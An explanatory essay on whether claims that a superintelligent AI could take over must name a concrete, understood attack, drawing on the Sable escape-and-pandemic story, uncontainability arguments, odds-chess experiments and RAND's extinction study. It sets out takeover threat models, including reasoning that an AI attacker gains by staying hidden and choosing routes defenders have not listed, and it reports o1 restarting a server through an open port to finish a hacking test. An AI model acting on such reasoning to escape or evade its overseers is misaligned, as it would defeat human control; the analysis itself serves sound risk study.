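# Must an argument for AI takeover name an attack we already understand?

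## What the dispute is about

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, by force or otherwise. Most writing on the subject is about whether AI systems would come to want a takeover and whether anyone could prevent one. A narrower dispute is about whether someone who believes that a much more capable AI could defeat humanity must be able to say how it would do so.

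The question came up at the TED conference in 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, gave a six-minute talk predicting that an AI smarter than humanity would kill everyone. He said he could not predict exactly how the conflict would go, only that the AI would find quick and reliable means and that humanity would lose. *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* compares this to playing Stockfish, a top chess program, which anyone in the room could predict would beat them without being able to predict its moves. Chris Anderson, who ran TED at the time, asked for one or two possibilities anyway. Yudkowsky suggested extreme persuasion, engineered biology, and machinery built on stronger bonds than living cells use, and warned that the later ones were harder to follow. Anderson took this to mean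 that the real attack would be even more devious, and asked how that was a likely pathway.

Two years later, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, supplied a story. Three chapters of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* follow an AI called Sable, which copies itself out of its developer's computers, gains access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic and eventually takes over the planet. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) identifies possible defenses at several steps in the plot. Tighter security might have kept Sable from escaping the company or, at the laboratories, prevented the pandemic.

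People who agree that AI takeover is a danger disagree about how to answer when someone asks how it would happen. Replying "it would find a way" sounds like evasion, but describing a specific attack prompts the listener to suggest a fix for the vulnerability it relies on.

### The terms

Takeover differs from "loss of control", the phrase that official documents prefer. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes the definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This definition does not require that an AI be in charge or that humans go extinct. Even the cases in which people can never regain control range from dystopias to a world where humans merely stop mattering. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026)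 argues that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. Its examples of AI weakening human control include officials who rely on AI recommendations when deciding whether to use force, which may be serious but is not a takeover.

Holden Karnofsky uses the word "defeat" literally in his 2022 Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He means an outcome in which everyone is dead, enslaved or forcibly contained, and he expressly excludes subtle manipulation. "Takeover" covers that outcome and also quieter ones, provided that AI systems end up with lasting control that people did not want them to have.

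A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, but definitions vary. Yudkowsky and Soares, as Kraus quotes them, describe both a machine that exceeds every human at almost every mental task and one "smarter than humanity collectively", which is a much higher bar. An AI could beat each living chemist at chemistry and still know less than all chemists together. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 that gives another definition. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's office, a system qualifies if it meets either of two tests: it matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or it is able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second test may make sense in a statute meant to ban whatever is dangerous, but it is useless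 for settling this dispute because it makes "a superintelligence could take over" true by definition.

NIST's *threat modeling* entry, in the glossary of the US standards agency, describes a form of risk assessment that models both the attack side and the defense side of a system. A threat model is therefore a description of who might attack, what they can do, which routes they might take, and what is to be protected. For a house, it might list a burglar with a crowbar, the doors and windows, and the jewelry upstairs. An attack route is one particular way of getting from the attacker's starting position to success, such as climbing through the kitchen window, taking the jewelry from upstairs, and getting away. CISA's *Explore Terms*, a US government glossary, defines an "attack surface" as the set of ways an adversary can enter a system and potentially cause damage. Entry is only the start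 of a route. A burglar can get in and still leave with nothing, and an AI that escapes from its developer's computers would need to take further steps to take over the world.

A route to AI takeover is understood if present-day experts can describe its steps and judge whether they are feasible. The literature on AI takeover describes fewer such routes than its size suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a lack of detailed threat modeling among the key gaps in the evidence on loss of control.

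### Three ways for a route to lie outside current understanding

The claim that an AI might attack in a way "we don't understand" can refer to three kinds of attack route, which we can call unlisted, unbuilt and undiscovered. Much of the argument goes wrong because one person means a modest version of the claim and the other hears an exotic one.

An attack that nobody has listed need not depend on new science. *Real is rich*, an article on how tangled real problems are, gives the example of a chess game between two people at an actual table. A player who wants to win can bribe the opponent with candy, switch the pieces while the opponent looks away, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. Each of these is easy to understand, yet an honest player preparing for the match would study openings and could never list every such trick. A setting like this is called a rich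 domain. *Rich domain* defines it as one where the possible strategies are too many and too irregular for us to search out all the best ones, and where the known rules give us no easy way to exclude surprises. Even tic-tac-toe is rich when played against a person in a room, though the formal game is not.

An attacker does not have to be brilliant to find a method of attack that nobody has listed. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on an AI alignment wiki, describes an AI that is less competent than a human overall but could still surprise us because it searches among possibilities that humans handle badly. Such surprises therefore do not depend on claims about superintelligence, and do not by themselves support them.

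An unbuilt route relies on something that science permits but nobody can make yet. People could see from birds that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone could build a powered machine that carried a person. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares use airplanes, nuclear weapons and rockets as examples of things that once seemed unattainable although physics allowed them all along. Their point there is that superintelligence itself may be another example. An attack of this kind would use technology that experts can sketch but not produce, such as the self-copying microscopic factories in the Sable story. Kraus objects that inventing these factories might be slow and hard even for a machine somewhat smarter than people, but doesn't call them impossible.

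An undiscovered route depends on facts that nobody has found. The usual example is the air conditioner. The article *Strong uncontainability* describes someone from the tenth century trying to guess how people in the twentieth will cool their houses. That person might sensibly suggest building where the weather is cooler or diverting a stream through the living room, but would not think of an air conditioner, however ingenious they were. An air conditioner works because a gas heats up when compressed and cools when it expands, which lets it absorb heat indoors and release it outside. Someone who does not know how pressure relates to temperature could study the exact blueprint and still not expect cold air to come out. Strong uncontainability is an agent's ability to win by strategies like this, which we would not expect to work even if we saw them.

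The three kinds of attack can be told apart by how a competent expert today would judge the complete plan. If the attack is merely unlisted, the expert would see at once that it would work. If it is unbuilt, the expert would agree that it would work for anyone who could make the parts. If it is undiscovered, the expert would wrongly predict that it would fail.

Evidence for one kind of route is not evidence for another. Burglars have long used windows that owners forgot, but this gives us no information about unknown laws of nature. Similarly, a physicist who is confident, with good reason, that no large surprises remain in everyday physics has not ruled out a bribe. Some cases are hard to classify. Yudkowsky told Anderson that the brain is a good target because we do not know exactly how it works. An AI that persuaded people with a new combination of the known tricks of salesmen and cult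 leaders would be using an unlisted route. If it relied on a fact about the brain that no scientist has found, the route would be undiscovered. The two might look much the same to an observer.

### "Some route works" and "this route works"

The other confusion is logical. A person who tells a specific story claims that one named route would succeed. A person who says that the AI would find a way claims only that at least one route would succeed, without saying which.

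The claim that a particular attack would work implies the general claim that some attack would work. The reverse does not follow, so a critic who shows that the particular attack would fail has not refuted the general claim. To do that, the critic would have to show that every attack would fail, including those nobody has listed. Checking every case is sometimes possible. Tic-tac-toe, for example, has few enough games to check one by one and confirm that a careful player never has to lose. When there are too many cases to check, the critic needs a general reason that covers them all.

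A critic's failure to rule out every route to AI takeover doesn't prove that one exists, just as a house doesn't have a hidden weak spot merely because no one has shown that it has none. A great many claims can't be ruled out, and most of them are false. Anyone who asserts that some route exists still has to give a reason, either a working example or an argument from the attacker's general advantage.

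Since W(a) implies that some route works, the probability that some route works is at least the probability that a does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener gives 5 percent to a particular story and 20 percent to takeover by any route, including that story. If a critic then refutes the story, the listener should remove its 5 points and rescale what is left. This gives 15/95, or about 16 percent, a modest drop from 20.

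This assumes that the listener learns only that the story fails. Often they also learn why, and the reason can matter more. The objection that a particular laboratory checks its orders rules out only one plot. Kraus also suggests that cheap AI monitors could continuously read an advanced system's memory, outputs and emails for signs of malice. If that worked, it would hamper every plan that depends on secrecy, including plans nobody has listed, so a critic who raises it has begun to address the general claim.

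A third claim concerns which route the AI would actually take. *When discussing AI doom barriers propose specific plausible*, a forum post about Anderson's question, separates "how would an AI do it?" from "how could an AI do it?" Answering the "would" question means predicting the attacker's choice, while answering the "could" question only takes one example, however dull, to show that the thing is possible. For instance, the post says an AI without a body could make ice cubes by ordering an ice maker online and hiring someone to switch it on. The AI might well do something cleverer, and if the ice maker were sold out, that wouldn't show that the AI couldn't get ice. According to the post, Anderson was asking the "could" question and got an answer to the "would" question. That seems right about the first request, for "one or two possibilities", but Anderson's follow-up, about a likely pathway,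 is closer to "would".

### What the dispute leaves aside

Whether an AI would want to attack is a separate question. Karnofsky explicitly sets it aside and asks the reader to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity. Kraus also separates the difficulty of alignment (getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend) from whether an attack would succeed, and finds both questions unsettled.

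There is some evidence about motive, but it is thin. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that might lead to loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They rated the evidence "weakly plausible" overall, a grade that reflects its quality and direction and is not a probability. No study was sound enough to support a stronger finding that a property is present, mostly because results from artificial test settings may not carry over to real use. The systems covered date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the verdict is only weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Several of the eight properties, such as persuasion and autonomous replication, are abilities more than motives. None of these findings show whether an attack would succeed, which is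 a separate question from whether any AI would try.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give no date. Adler, in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists things the book does not argue, including when superintelligence will arrive, how someone will build it, and by what steps it would kill people. The disputed claim is that an AI with certain abilities could take over if it existed and set out to do so, and one can assess that claim without forecasting when such an AI will arrive.

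Timing still matters in one way, because an attack's success also depends on how well equipped the defenders are at the time. Kraus complains that in the Sable story the rest of the world stands still, with no meaningful regulation and nobody suspecting an AI. By the time a superintelligence exists, the defenders may have billions of capable AI agents of their own. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on our side. So anyone who claims that "humanity" would lose needs to specify when the attack happens and what equipment the defenders have, as a good threat model would.

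People take roughly three positions on the remaining question. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that we can predict the winner without knowing the method. Their book calls the outcome an "easy call" and the details "hard calls", as AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains. Others hold that nobody can assess a threat without a stated mechanism. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* plainly asks for one, namely how an AI inside a computer would come to command large physical resources. A third group argues to skeptics only from routes the skeptics already accept, and treats the result as the least an attacker could do. Karnofsky does this when he assumes AIs no more capable than people.

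## The view that the attack need not be one we understand

In the coda to the Sable story, quoted in SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they are predicting only the ending, and that the story is "not strange enough" to be close to the real thing.

The best case for being confident that an AI would win, even without knowing how it would attack, starts with ordinary contests. People can often tell who will win one without knowing what moves the winner will make. The winner may also rely on facts the loser does not have. Finally, an attacker that can choose its route has good reason to choose one the defenders have not prepared for. If it does, their list of possible attacks is a poor guide to the actual one.

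### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's account of trying to sell a story about a human with artificially increased intelligence. According to Vinge, the editor John Campbell wrote back that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write this story. To work out exactly what a much smarter character would do, the author would have to be that smart.

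The article makes the same point about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers had to give up predicting its exact moves in order to build a program that played better than they did, but they still knew that its moves would tend toward a win. Vingean unpredictability is the inability to predict the exact actions of an agent smarter than oneself. It can go together with greater confidence about the outcome.

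Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you assign a probability to every legal option. An imaginary program called RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. You expect the same thing from both programs on any single move, but you expect the two games to end very differently.

A surprising move also means opposite things in the two games. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, it estimated that this move gave it a better chance of winning than any other, including the ones you thought best. You have probably overlooked something good about the move, and should expect the rest of the game to go worse for you. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it picked the move at random, and the move is probably as bad as you thought.

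Someone who asks how an AI would attack may find every proposed method unlikely and still have no reason to expect the AI to fail. Similarly, a chess player who gives each of 20 legal moves a 5 percent chance of being Deep Blue's next move has no reason to expect Deep Blue to lose.

The argument needs a known goal and a known gap in skill, and chess supplies both. Elo ratings measure the gap. The stronger player's expected score, with a draw counting as half a win, is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the difference in rating. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal gives ratings of 3549 for the engine Stockfish 14 and 2853 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player. The 696-point difference gives Stockfish an expected score of about 98 percent. With a 100-point edge, its expected score would be 64 percent, and the result would not be easy to predict.

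We can predict that Stockfish will beat a person because strong engines and strong people have played many games, but no AI has ever fought humanity, so we have no similar record for predicting a takeover. The closest precedent is one that AI Frontiers reports from the book: intelligence made humans the dominant species, so a greater intelligence should take our place. That is a single case, and the gap in intelligence between humans and other species is enormous. Yudkowsky and Soares also extend their prediction to an AI about as capable as a "moderately genius human", which would rely on making many copies of itself and working faster and without breaks. Such an AI might win, but the comparison with Stockfish does little to support that prediction, because Stockfish's individual moves are better than ours.

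### Winning with facts the loser lacks

Deep Blue's moves were often surprising, but a commentator could usually explain them after the game. A machine could likewise defeat humanity using only attacks that we had not listed in advance but could understand once we saw them. The claim that we might not understand the attack even with the plan in front of us is stronger and needs separate support.

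Arbital defines an agent as cognitively uncontainable when we cannot hold all of its possibilities in our own minds. An agent may be uncontainable in one domain but not in another. A beginner cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over. Agents are most likely to be uncontainable in rich domains, where there are too many strategies to search. A strongly uncontainable agent also wins by using facts we lack, just as someone with an air conditioner in the tenth century would have used facts that people did not yet know.

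If the real attack would be like the air conditioner, a correct answer to Anderson's question at TED would have sounded wrong to everyone in the room, including Yudkowsky. If a described attack sounds far-fetched, that would then be only weak evidence against it. But drawings of machines that don't work also look far-fetched, and a tenth-century judge who looked at a hundred strange blueprints would be right to reject nearly all of them. We know from the air conditioner that such a judge can be mistaken, but not how often.

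Yudkowsky expects the mistake to matter because intelligence produces new technology. In the *Transcript* of a follow-up Q&A for the podcast Bankless, co-host David Hoffman suggests that an AI on the internet would need advances in robotics before it could act in the physical world. Yudkowsky replies that the AI could act there if it could invent the technology itself, even if humans did not already have it. Humans overtook chimpanzees by inventing new things, not by making cleverer use of the grass and trees on the savanna.

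But people in the tenth and twentieth centuries had the same kind of brain. A thousand years of accumulated experiment, instruments and industry separated them. The article that defines strong uncontainability takes this as support, arguing that if such a gap can open between equal brains, a better brain should open a wider one. One could also conclude that this kind of knowledge comes from long contact with the world, which a fast thinker cannot simply skip. How much an AI could skip will vary between sciences, and nanotechnology is the usual test case.

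The same article gives two main reasons for expecting strong uncontainability. The first is that some domains are both complicated and partly unknown. Human psychology, for example, has many pathways nobody has mapped, and the ways people have found to exploit it were often surprising. The second is an induction from history. People in the tenth century were wrong about what was possible, and so were people in later centuries, so it would be odd if we were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

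It also gives reasons against this view, since we understand some domains well. Chemists have observed the rules of chemical reactions with great precision and know how they arise from the underlying physics, so we can be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary non-radioactive reagents. But this rules out only one method of getting gold, and an agent that wanted some could still buy it. To rule out an attack by appeal to known science, a defender would need to show that every way of reaching the attacker's goal runs into a limit like this one.

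The other counterargument starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of alien civilizations in a universe that seems to have room for many. If unknown physics allowed faster-than-light travel, aliens could have reached us from much farther away, and their absence would be harder to explain. Their absence is therefore weak evidence against such physics. This argument works best against powers whose effects would be visible across space, and it provides almost no evidence against an unknown fact of neuroscience or virology that an AI could exploit on one planet.

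Simple games also set a limit, since no agent, however smart, can beat a careful player at tic-tac-toe. But Arbital adds that every game and every computer sits inside the real world. A program that turned its circuits into a radio, got onto the internet and paid a bystander to punch its opponent would no longer be limited to the game's moves. The defender therefore has to establish that a domain is closed, and people may wrongly believe that it is.

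These articles express less confidence in their estimates than the book's tone conveys. The article with the chess player who bribes an opponent with candy proposes, as a working rule, assigning any superintelligence at least a one-third probability of being cognitively uncontainable, unless its options are about as simple as reporting whether mathematical statements have proofs. That figure covers only the chance that we could not foresee the agent's strategies, not the chance that it would beat us. The article on strong uncontainability leaves open whether, under the best conditions, the chance that we had genuinely contained an AI with no rich way of communicating with people would be nearer 20 or 80 percent.

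### Why an attacker would leave the defender's list

Even if attacks that we would not understand exist, an AI might have no reason to use one. In a sentence from Chapter 6 of the book, quoted in SuperSummary's study guide, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the less we understand a part of reality, the more we should expect a smarter mind to be able to do things there "that you wouldn't understand even after seeing them happen." That claim is about what the mind can do there and doesn't imply that it would choose to do it.

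An attacker that compares all the routes open to it and takes the most promising will tend to choose one that nobody prepared for. Defenders put their effort into the routes they have thought of, which makes those routes less promising. The attacker need not prefer unfamiliar routes for this to happen. A burglar who tries every entrance will end up using one that the owner forgot, because the owner locked the others.

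The attacks that experts can describe are a biased sample of the attacks that might come, because people have had a chance to block the ones they can describe. So even if each of the ten attacks in the literature would probably fail, it doesn't follow that attacks in general would probably fail.

The book gives a small example of a machine taking a route no one had planned for. As AI Frontiers retells it, OpenAI's model o1 was taking a test in which it had to break into computer systems and retrieve files. The programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers. The model found an open port, used it to start the server itself, and finished the task. The programmers could follow everything it had done afterward.

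That example supports the selection argument for unlisted routes, but gives it much less support for undiscovered ones, because the attacker has to understand the route too. If nobody knows how some part of the brain works, the AI may not know either, and a plan that depends on guesses about it may fail and expose the attacker. An attacker should look for areas it understands much better than the defender does. It has the most room to gain that advantage where humans know least, but there it also has the least human research to learn from and the most experiments left to do, possibly in view of the people it is trying to surprise.

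An attacker with a large enough advantage in ordinary skills would not need a surprise. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* gives an argument for AI takeover that does not appeal to unknown science. It uses an analogy to Dota 2, a video game in which teams of five compete and player ratings run from 0 to about 14,000. If every 1,500 points of rating triples the odds that a player's team will win, then someone rated 14,000 who joins an otherwise even game at the 2,000 level is eight steps ahead, which gives their team odds of 3^8, or 6,561 to 1. The expert wins by making slightly better choices more consistently, and spectators can usually explain why the expert made each one.

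On this account, we could understand what the AI was doing and it would still beat us. The post weakens its case by defining intelligence as the ability to decide what happens despite opposition. An AI more intelligent than humans then wins by definition, and it remains uncertain whether anyone could build one. The figure of 6,561 to 1 is also based on the assumption that the expert starts with the same equipment as everyone else.

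### A toy calculation

Some invented numbers make the selection argument easier to inspect. They are only an illustration, and estimate nothing about any real AI.

Suppose that defenders have listed 10 routes and block each with 95 percent reliability. If the routes succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. Suppose there are also 50 routes that nobody has listed, each with only a 2 percent chance of working. The probability that at least one of those works is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. The probability that at least one of all 60 routes works is about 78 percent.

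If the defenders raise their reliability on the listed routes from 95 to 99 percent, the attacker's chance of success through those routes drops from 40 percent to about 10, but the chance through any route drops only from 78 percent to 67. Even if the defense of the listed routes were perfect, the attacker would still have a 64 percent chance through the others. Those who hold that the attack need not be one we understand can fairly conclude that excellent work on known threats may accomplish little if most of the danger lies elsewhere.

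Whether most of the danger comes from unlisted routes depends on how many there are and how likely each is to work, and nobody knows either number. The table gives the probability that at least one route works for a few values of each.

| Unlisted routes | 0.02% chance each | 0.2% chance each | 2% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 50 | 1% | 10% | 64% |
| 500 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

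The answers run from almost nothing to near certainty, and the argument so far gives no reason to prefer one cell over another. It is also unclear how to count routes, since "through the window" could be one route or a separate one for each window. The count matters less than it seems, because when the probabilities are small the result is close to 1 − e^(−Np), where N is the number of routes and p is the chance that each would work. The result therefore depends almost entirely on Np, the average number of unlisted routes that would work. In the original example, Np is 50 × 0.02 = 1. Anyone who accepts those inputs has already accepted that, on average, one unlisted attack on humanity would succeed, and the figure of 64 percent is mostly that assumption in another form.

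The attacker also has to find the route that works. If it can test its options in secret, or is good enough at predicting results, one working route may be enough. If it gets only one attempt and cannot tell which routes would work, it would do better with a listed route, which has a 5 percent chance of success, than with an unlisted one, which has a 2 percent chance. So the selection argument depends on an attacker that can judge its own plans well, which is plausible for a superintelligence but less so for the weaker AI in the Sable story.

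The other weak point is the assumption that the routes are independent. Many of them might depend on the same thing, such as the AI staying hidden from the people who run the computers. Suppose the AI has a 50 percent chance of staying hidden, and each unlisted route has a 4 percent chance of working if it does and none if it doesn't. Each route still has a 2 percent chance overall, but the probability that at least one of the 50 works falls from 64 percent to about 44 percent. If the chance of staying hidden is only 10 percent, and each route then works 20 percent of the time, the probability is 10 percent. If all 50 routes succeed or fail together, it is 2 percent, the same as for a single route.

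Dependence can also help the attacker. If blocking one route tends to open another, the probability can rise above 64 percent, in principle to 100. Defenders have some influence over how the routes depend on each other. Removing something many routes need, as Kraus's AI monitors would if they ended secrecy, helps far more than blocking one more attack. This answers the claim that defenders cannot defend against what they do not understand, provided they can identify a shared requirement and control it.

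### Chess with missing pieces

In chess, the rules are fixed, both players see everything, and the two sides start with equal forces. A conflict between AI and humanity would differ on all three points, and the differences do not all favor the same side. Looser rules would help whichever side is better at finding tricks, and hidden information would help whichever is better at deception. But humans would start with nearly all the power stations, factories and armies. They could also avoid the conflict by not building the AI or by switching it off early.

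In chess, a strong player can give a weaker one odds by starting without some pieces. titotal, an amateur with a rating of about 1100, used this to test the idea that the smarter side must win. By the rating formula, titotal had about 1 chance in 1.3 million against the chess engine Stockfish from an equal start. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten.

The method was to trade pieces. By the usual point values, titotal had 39 points of pieces to Stockfish's 30, an advantage of 30 percent. Trading off the bishops and knights on both sides would make that 27 to 18, or 50 percent, and leave the engine fewer pieces to set traps with. When Stockfish was missing two bishops instead, titotal won about half the games. When it was missing only a rook, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to win one.

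titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos on AI safety and had compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, a holder of the highest title in chess. Miles held that the details hardly matter, because one cannot expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal's reply was that an amateur can do so with an extra queen, and that an AI discovered early might face an even larger disadvantage, with the world's militaries against it while it still relied on humans for electricity and computers. titotal also conceded that secrets, betrayal and new technology would favor the smarter side, and that the experiment tells us very little about what would count as a queen in a real conflict. A comment under the post objected that an AI would not announce itself at its weakest, because detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence.

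Later results exposed another weakness in the experiment. Stockfish searches for the best moves against the best replies. When it is a queen down, it rates every line as lost against perfect play, and nothing in its search particularly favors the moves that would confuse an amateur. Volunteers have since trained versions of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, to play people from positions with pieces missing.

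This training had a large effect. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes two matches at fast time limits in which Leela played a leading grandmaster without one of its knights. In March 2024, a version with a regular network lost to David Navara, who won six games, lost two and drew two. In December, a version with a network trained for odds played Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's. Liang won one game, lost six and drew seven.

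By the following spring even the best players were losing badly. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds bots on home computers, reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, won one game of 16 with an extra knight and lost 13. Other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4 percent in 80 such games, without a win. Nakamura then played a match with an extra rook and lost that too, by 9.5 to 4.5. Kaufman recalls in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura had expected the bigger handicap to make more of a difference.

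A grandmaster with an extra knight and much more time to think could still beat Leela, though only narrowly. Joel Benjamin, a former US champion aged 60, played Leela in January 2025 with an extra knight and an hour on the clock, plus 30 seconds a move. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese news report on the match, gives the score as 4.5 to 3.5 for Benjamin. Extra time seems to help human players a great deal. In November 2025, 17 players, mostly of master strength or a little below, played Leela in Jerusalem with an extra rook and 90 minutes each. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Leela won 18 of the 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5, against opponents with an average rating of 2166. In three-minute games at the same odds, it had beaten players averaging 2714 by a wider margin. The project estimates that Leela performs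 about 600 rating points worse in slow games than in fast ones.

The most recent trial gave humans close to the advantage titotal had. In March 2026, Leela started without its queen against opponents who were missing one knight. Each side had three minutes plus one second a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only one player, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, beat Leela overall, by 20 to 14. The runner-up lost 32 to 25, and nobody else came close to even. Kaufman, who wrote the report, expects Leela's results to decline noticeably with every extra minute the humans get.

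These results contradict a simple version of each side's claim. Resources can make up for a large difference in skill, since Stockfish and Leela are both far stronger than Benjamin or Xiong from an equal start. But how much they make up for depends on how well suited the opponent is to the particular contest, how skilled the weaker side is at using its advantage, and how long that side has to think, so one cannot measure it once and rely on the result. It would have been a mistake to use titotal's games to measure how much safety a queen provides, because nobody had trained the program in those games to attack when behind. A defender who tests against today's AI systems could make the same mistake.

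Leela does better in odds chess by steering toward positions that its opponents understand poorly, much as the selection argument predicts for an AI attacker. An article on the chess website Lichess describes it avoiding exchanges even when this objectively worsens its position, and choosing pawn structures that people have little experience with. Some of these moves would probably be mistakes against an equal opponent. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler likewise observes that playing the best moves matters much less in odds chess than keeping up the tension, sometimes by giving away further pawns.

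In its odds games, which it starts with fewer pieces than its opponent, the chess engine Leela never uses a fact about chess that its opponents could not grasp. In Jerusalem, Leela Chess Zero found that Leela's wins came from complicated tactics that masters can usually spot given enough time. The humans who won all played with at least 97 percent accuracy, by the website's measure, while some who lost had reached 90 to 92. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, by an amateur who plays the bot, compares the experience to playing chess while tired. The player keeps blundering, and a win, when it comes, doesn't seem to have been that hard. The odds games are therefore good evidence that an opponent can win from far behind by routes nobody had listed, but they are no evidence about undiscovered routes. A game with complete and public rules could hardly provide such evidence.

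The weaker side can also steer the game toward positions that suit it. VnExpress reports that Benjamin won the first two games by locking the pawns into a closed, symmetrical formation, a type of position that chess engines have long handled badly. He could not get such a formation in the next two games, and drew both. Fourteen months later, playing without its queen and with much less time on the clock, Leela often aimed for closed positions itself. Leela Chess Zero explains that its human opponents found it hard to see how to win in these positions without giving back some of their extra material.

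## The view that a threat needs a stated mechanism

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over how it and its rivals develop AI, admitted in September 2026 to needing a better way to explain how AI would end humanity. "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios," Coxon wrote. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) also quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, who called the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" and said they help AI companies recruit a certain type of person.

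The remark about recruiting is a reason to distrust the companies, but it doesn't show that the arguments are wrong. Coxon's difficulty is more interesting. Coxon worked at a leading AI company and was worried enough to quit, but still struggles to say how the disaster would happen, so a listener may reasonably ask what supports the fear.

### Why insist on a mechanism

This view holds that nobody can assess a threat without either a mechanism or a record of past cases. It accepts that a threat can be real before anyone can describe it. Plague killed people for centuries before anyone knew the cause, but people could judge the danger from the deaths. An engineer judging a new type of reactor has no record of accidents but can follow the physics step by step. AI takeover has no past cases, so on this view any assessment of it must rest on a mechanism.

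Working through a mechanism can also overturn a common assumption. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), a panel discussion at the American research organization, the nuclear strategist Edward Geist uses the hydrogen bomb as an example. He thinks most laypeople would say it could drive humanity extinct. According to current science, today's weapons probably could not, but a country that really wanted to could apparently build an arsenal that might. Intuition alone would not have revealed that difference. If people misjudge a weapon that has existed since the 1950s, they have little reason to trust their first impression of a machine nobody has built, whether that impression is frightening or reassuring.

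When people don't name a mechanism, the same answer can refer to different risks. Asked whether AI poses an existential risk, two of the panel's five experts said yes, two said no, and Geist was unsure. Of the two who said yes, Benjamin Boudreaux feared that people would stop doing anything meaningful, which needs no superintelligence. Jeff Alstott's earlier answers were about engineered diseases and AIs "running off and doing bad things". It would be a mistake to count both as votes for one risk.

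A stated mechanism also helps governments choose a response. Another panelist, Nidhi Kalra, wanted people debating AI policy to ask what we would have to believe about the world to prefer one action over another, how much evidence the decision needs, and what we lose if we are wrong. If a government learns of a gap in how laboratories check their orders, it can work out the cost of closing it. But if it hears only that the AI would find a way, its one obvious response is to stop anyone from building the AI, which is also the most expensive response and so needs the most evidence. Even a defense that removes something many routes to takeover need, such as secrecy, requires someone to have described enough routes to see what they have in common.

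### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

RAND's May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, is the most serious attempt to meet this standard. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, explains the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and spread out for AI to kill them all.

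A single convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis. Its wording also meant that the team had to look for something they could describe, which is one reason they worked through known means of mass harm. They chose nuclear war, pathogens and climate change because people commonly regard these as existential risks. Vermeer calls pandemics and nuclear war "real, tangible concerns", and says the team doubted that forecasters' estimates of the risk from AI, often between 0 and 10 percent by 2100, were much use to policymakers. They could at least count warheads and survivors when studying known means. They set aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone, and they did not count the collapse of civilization as success.

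The nuclear analysis gave the most reassuring result. An AI that launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would cause a catastrophe, but people live in too many places for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the three ways the team considered that an AI might get the weapons fired: a government deliberately puts AI into the chain of decision, an AI deceives the people in charge, or it takes control without permission. The Los Angeles Times reports that the researchers concluded existing safeguards prevent this "at present", but that the answer could change.

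The size of the arsenal is a different kind of protection from the safeguards, which an AI might get around by a method nobody has thought of. The number of warheads would stay the same however the AI got control, so the analysis of arsenal size covers unlisted launch methods as well as listed ones. It doesn't cover an AI that got people to build a much larger arsenal, the possibility Geist raised.

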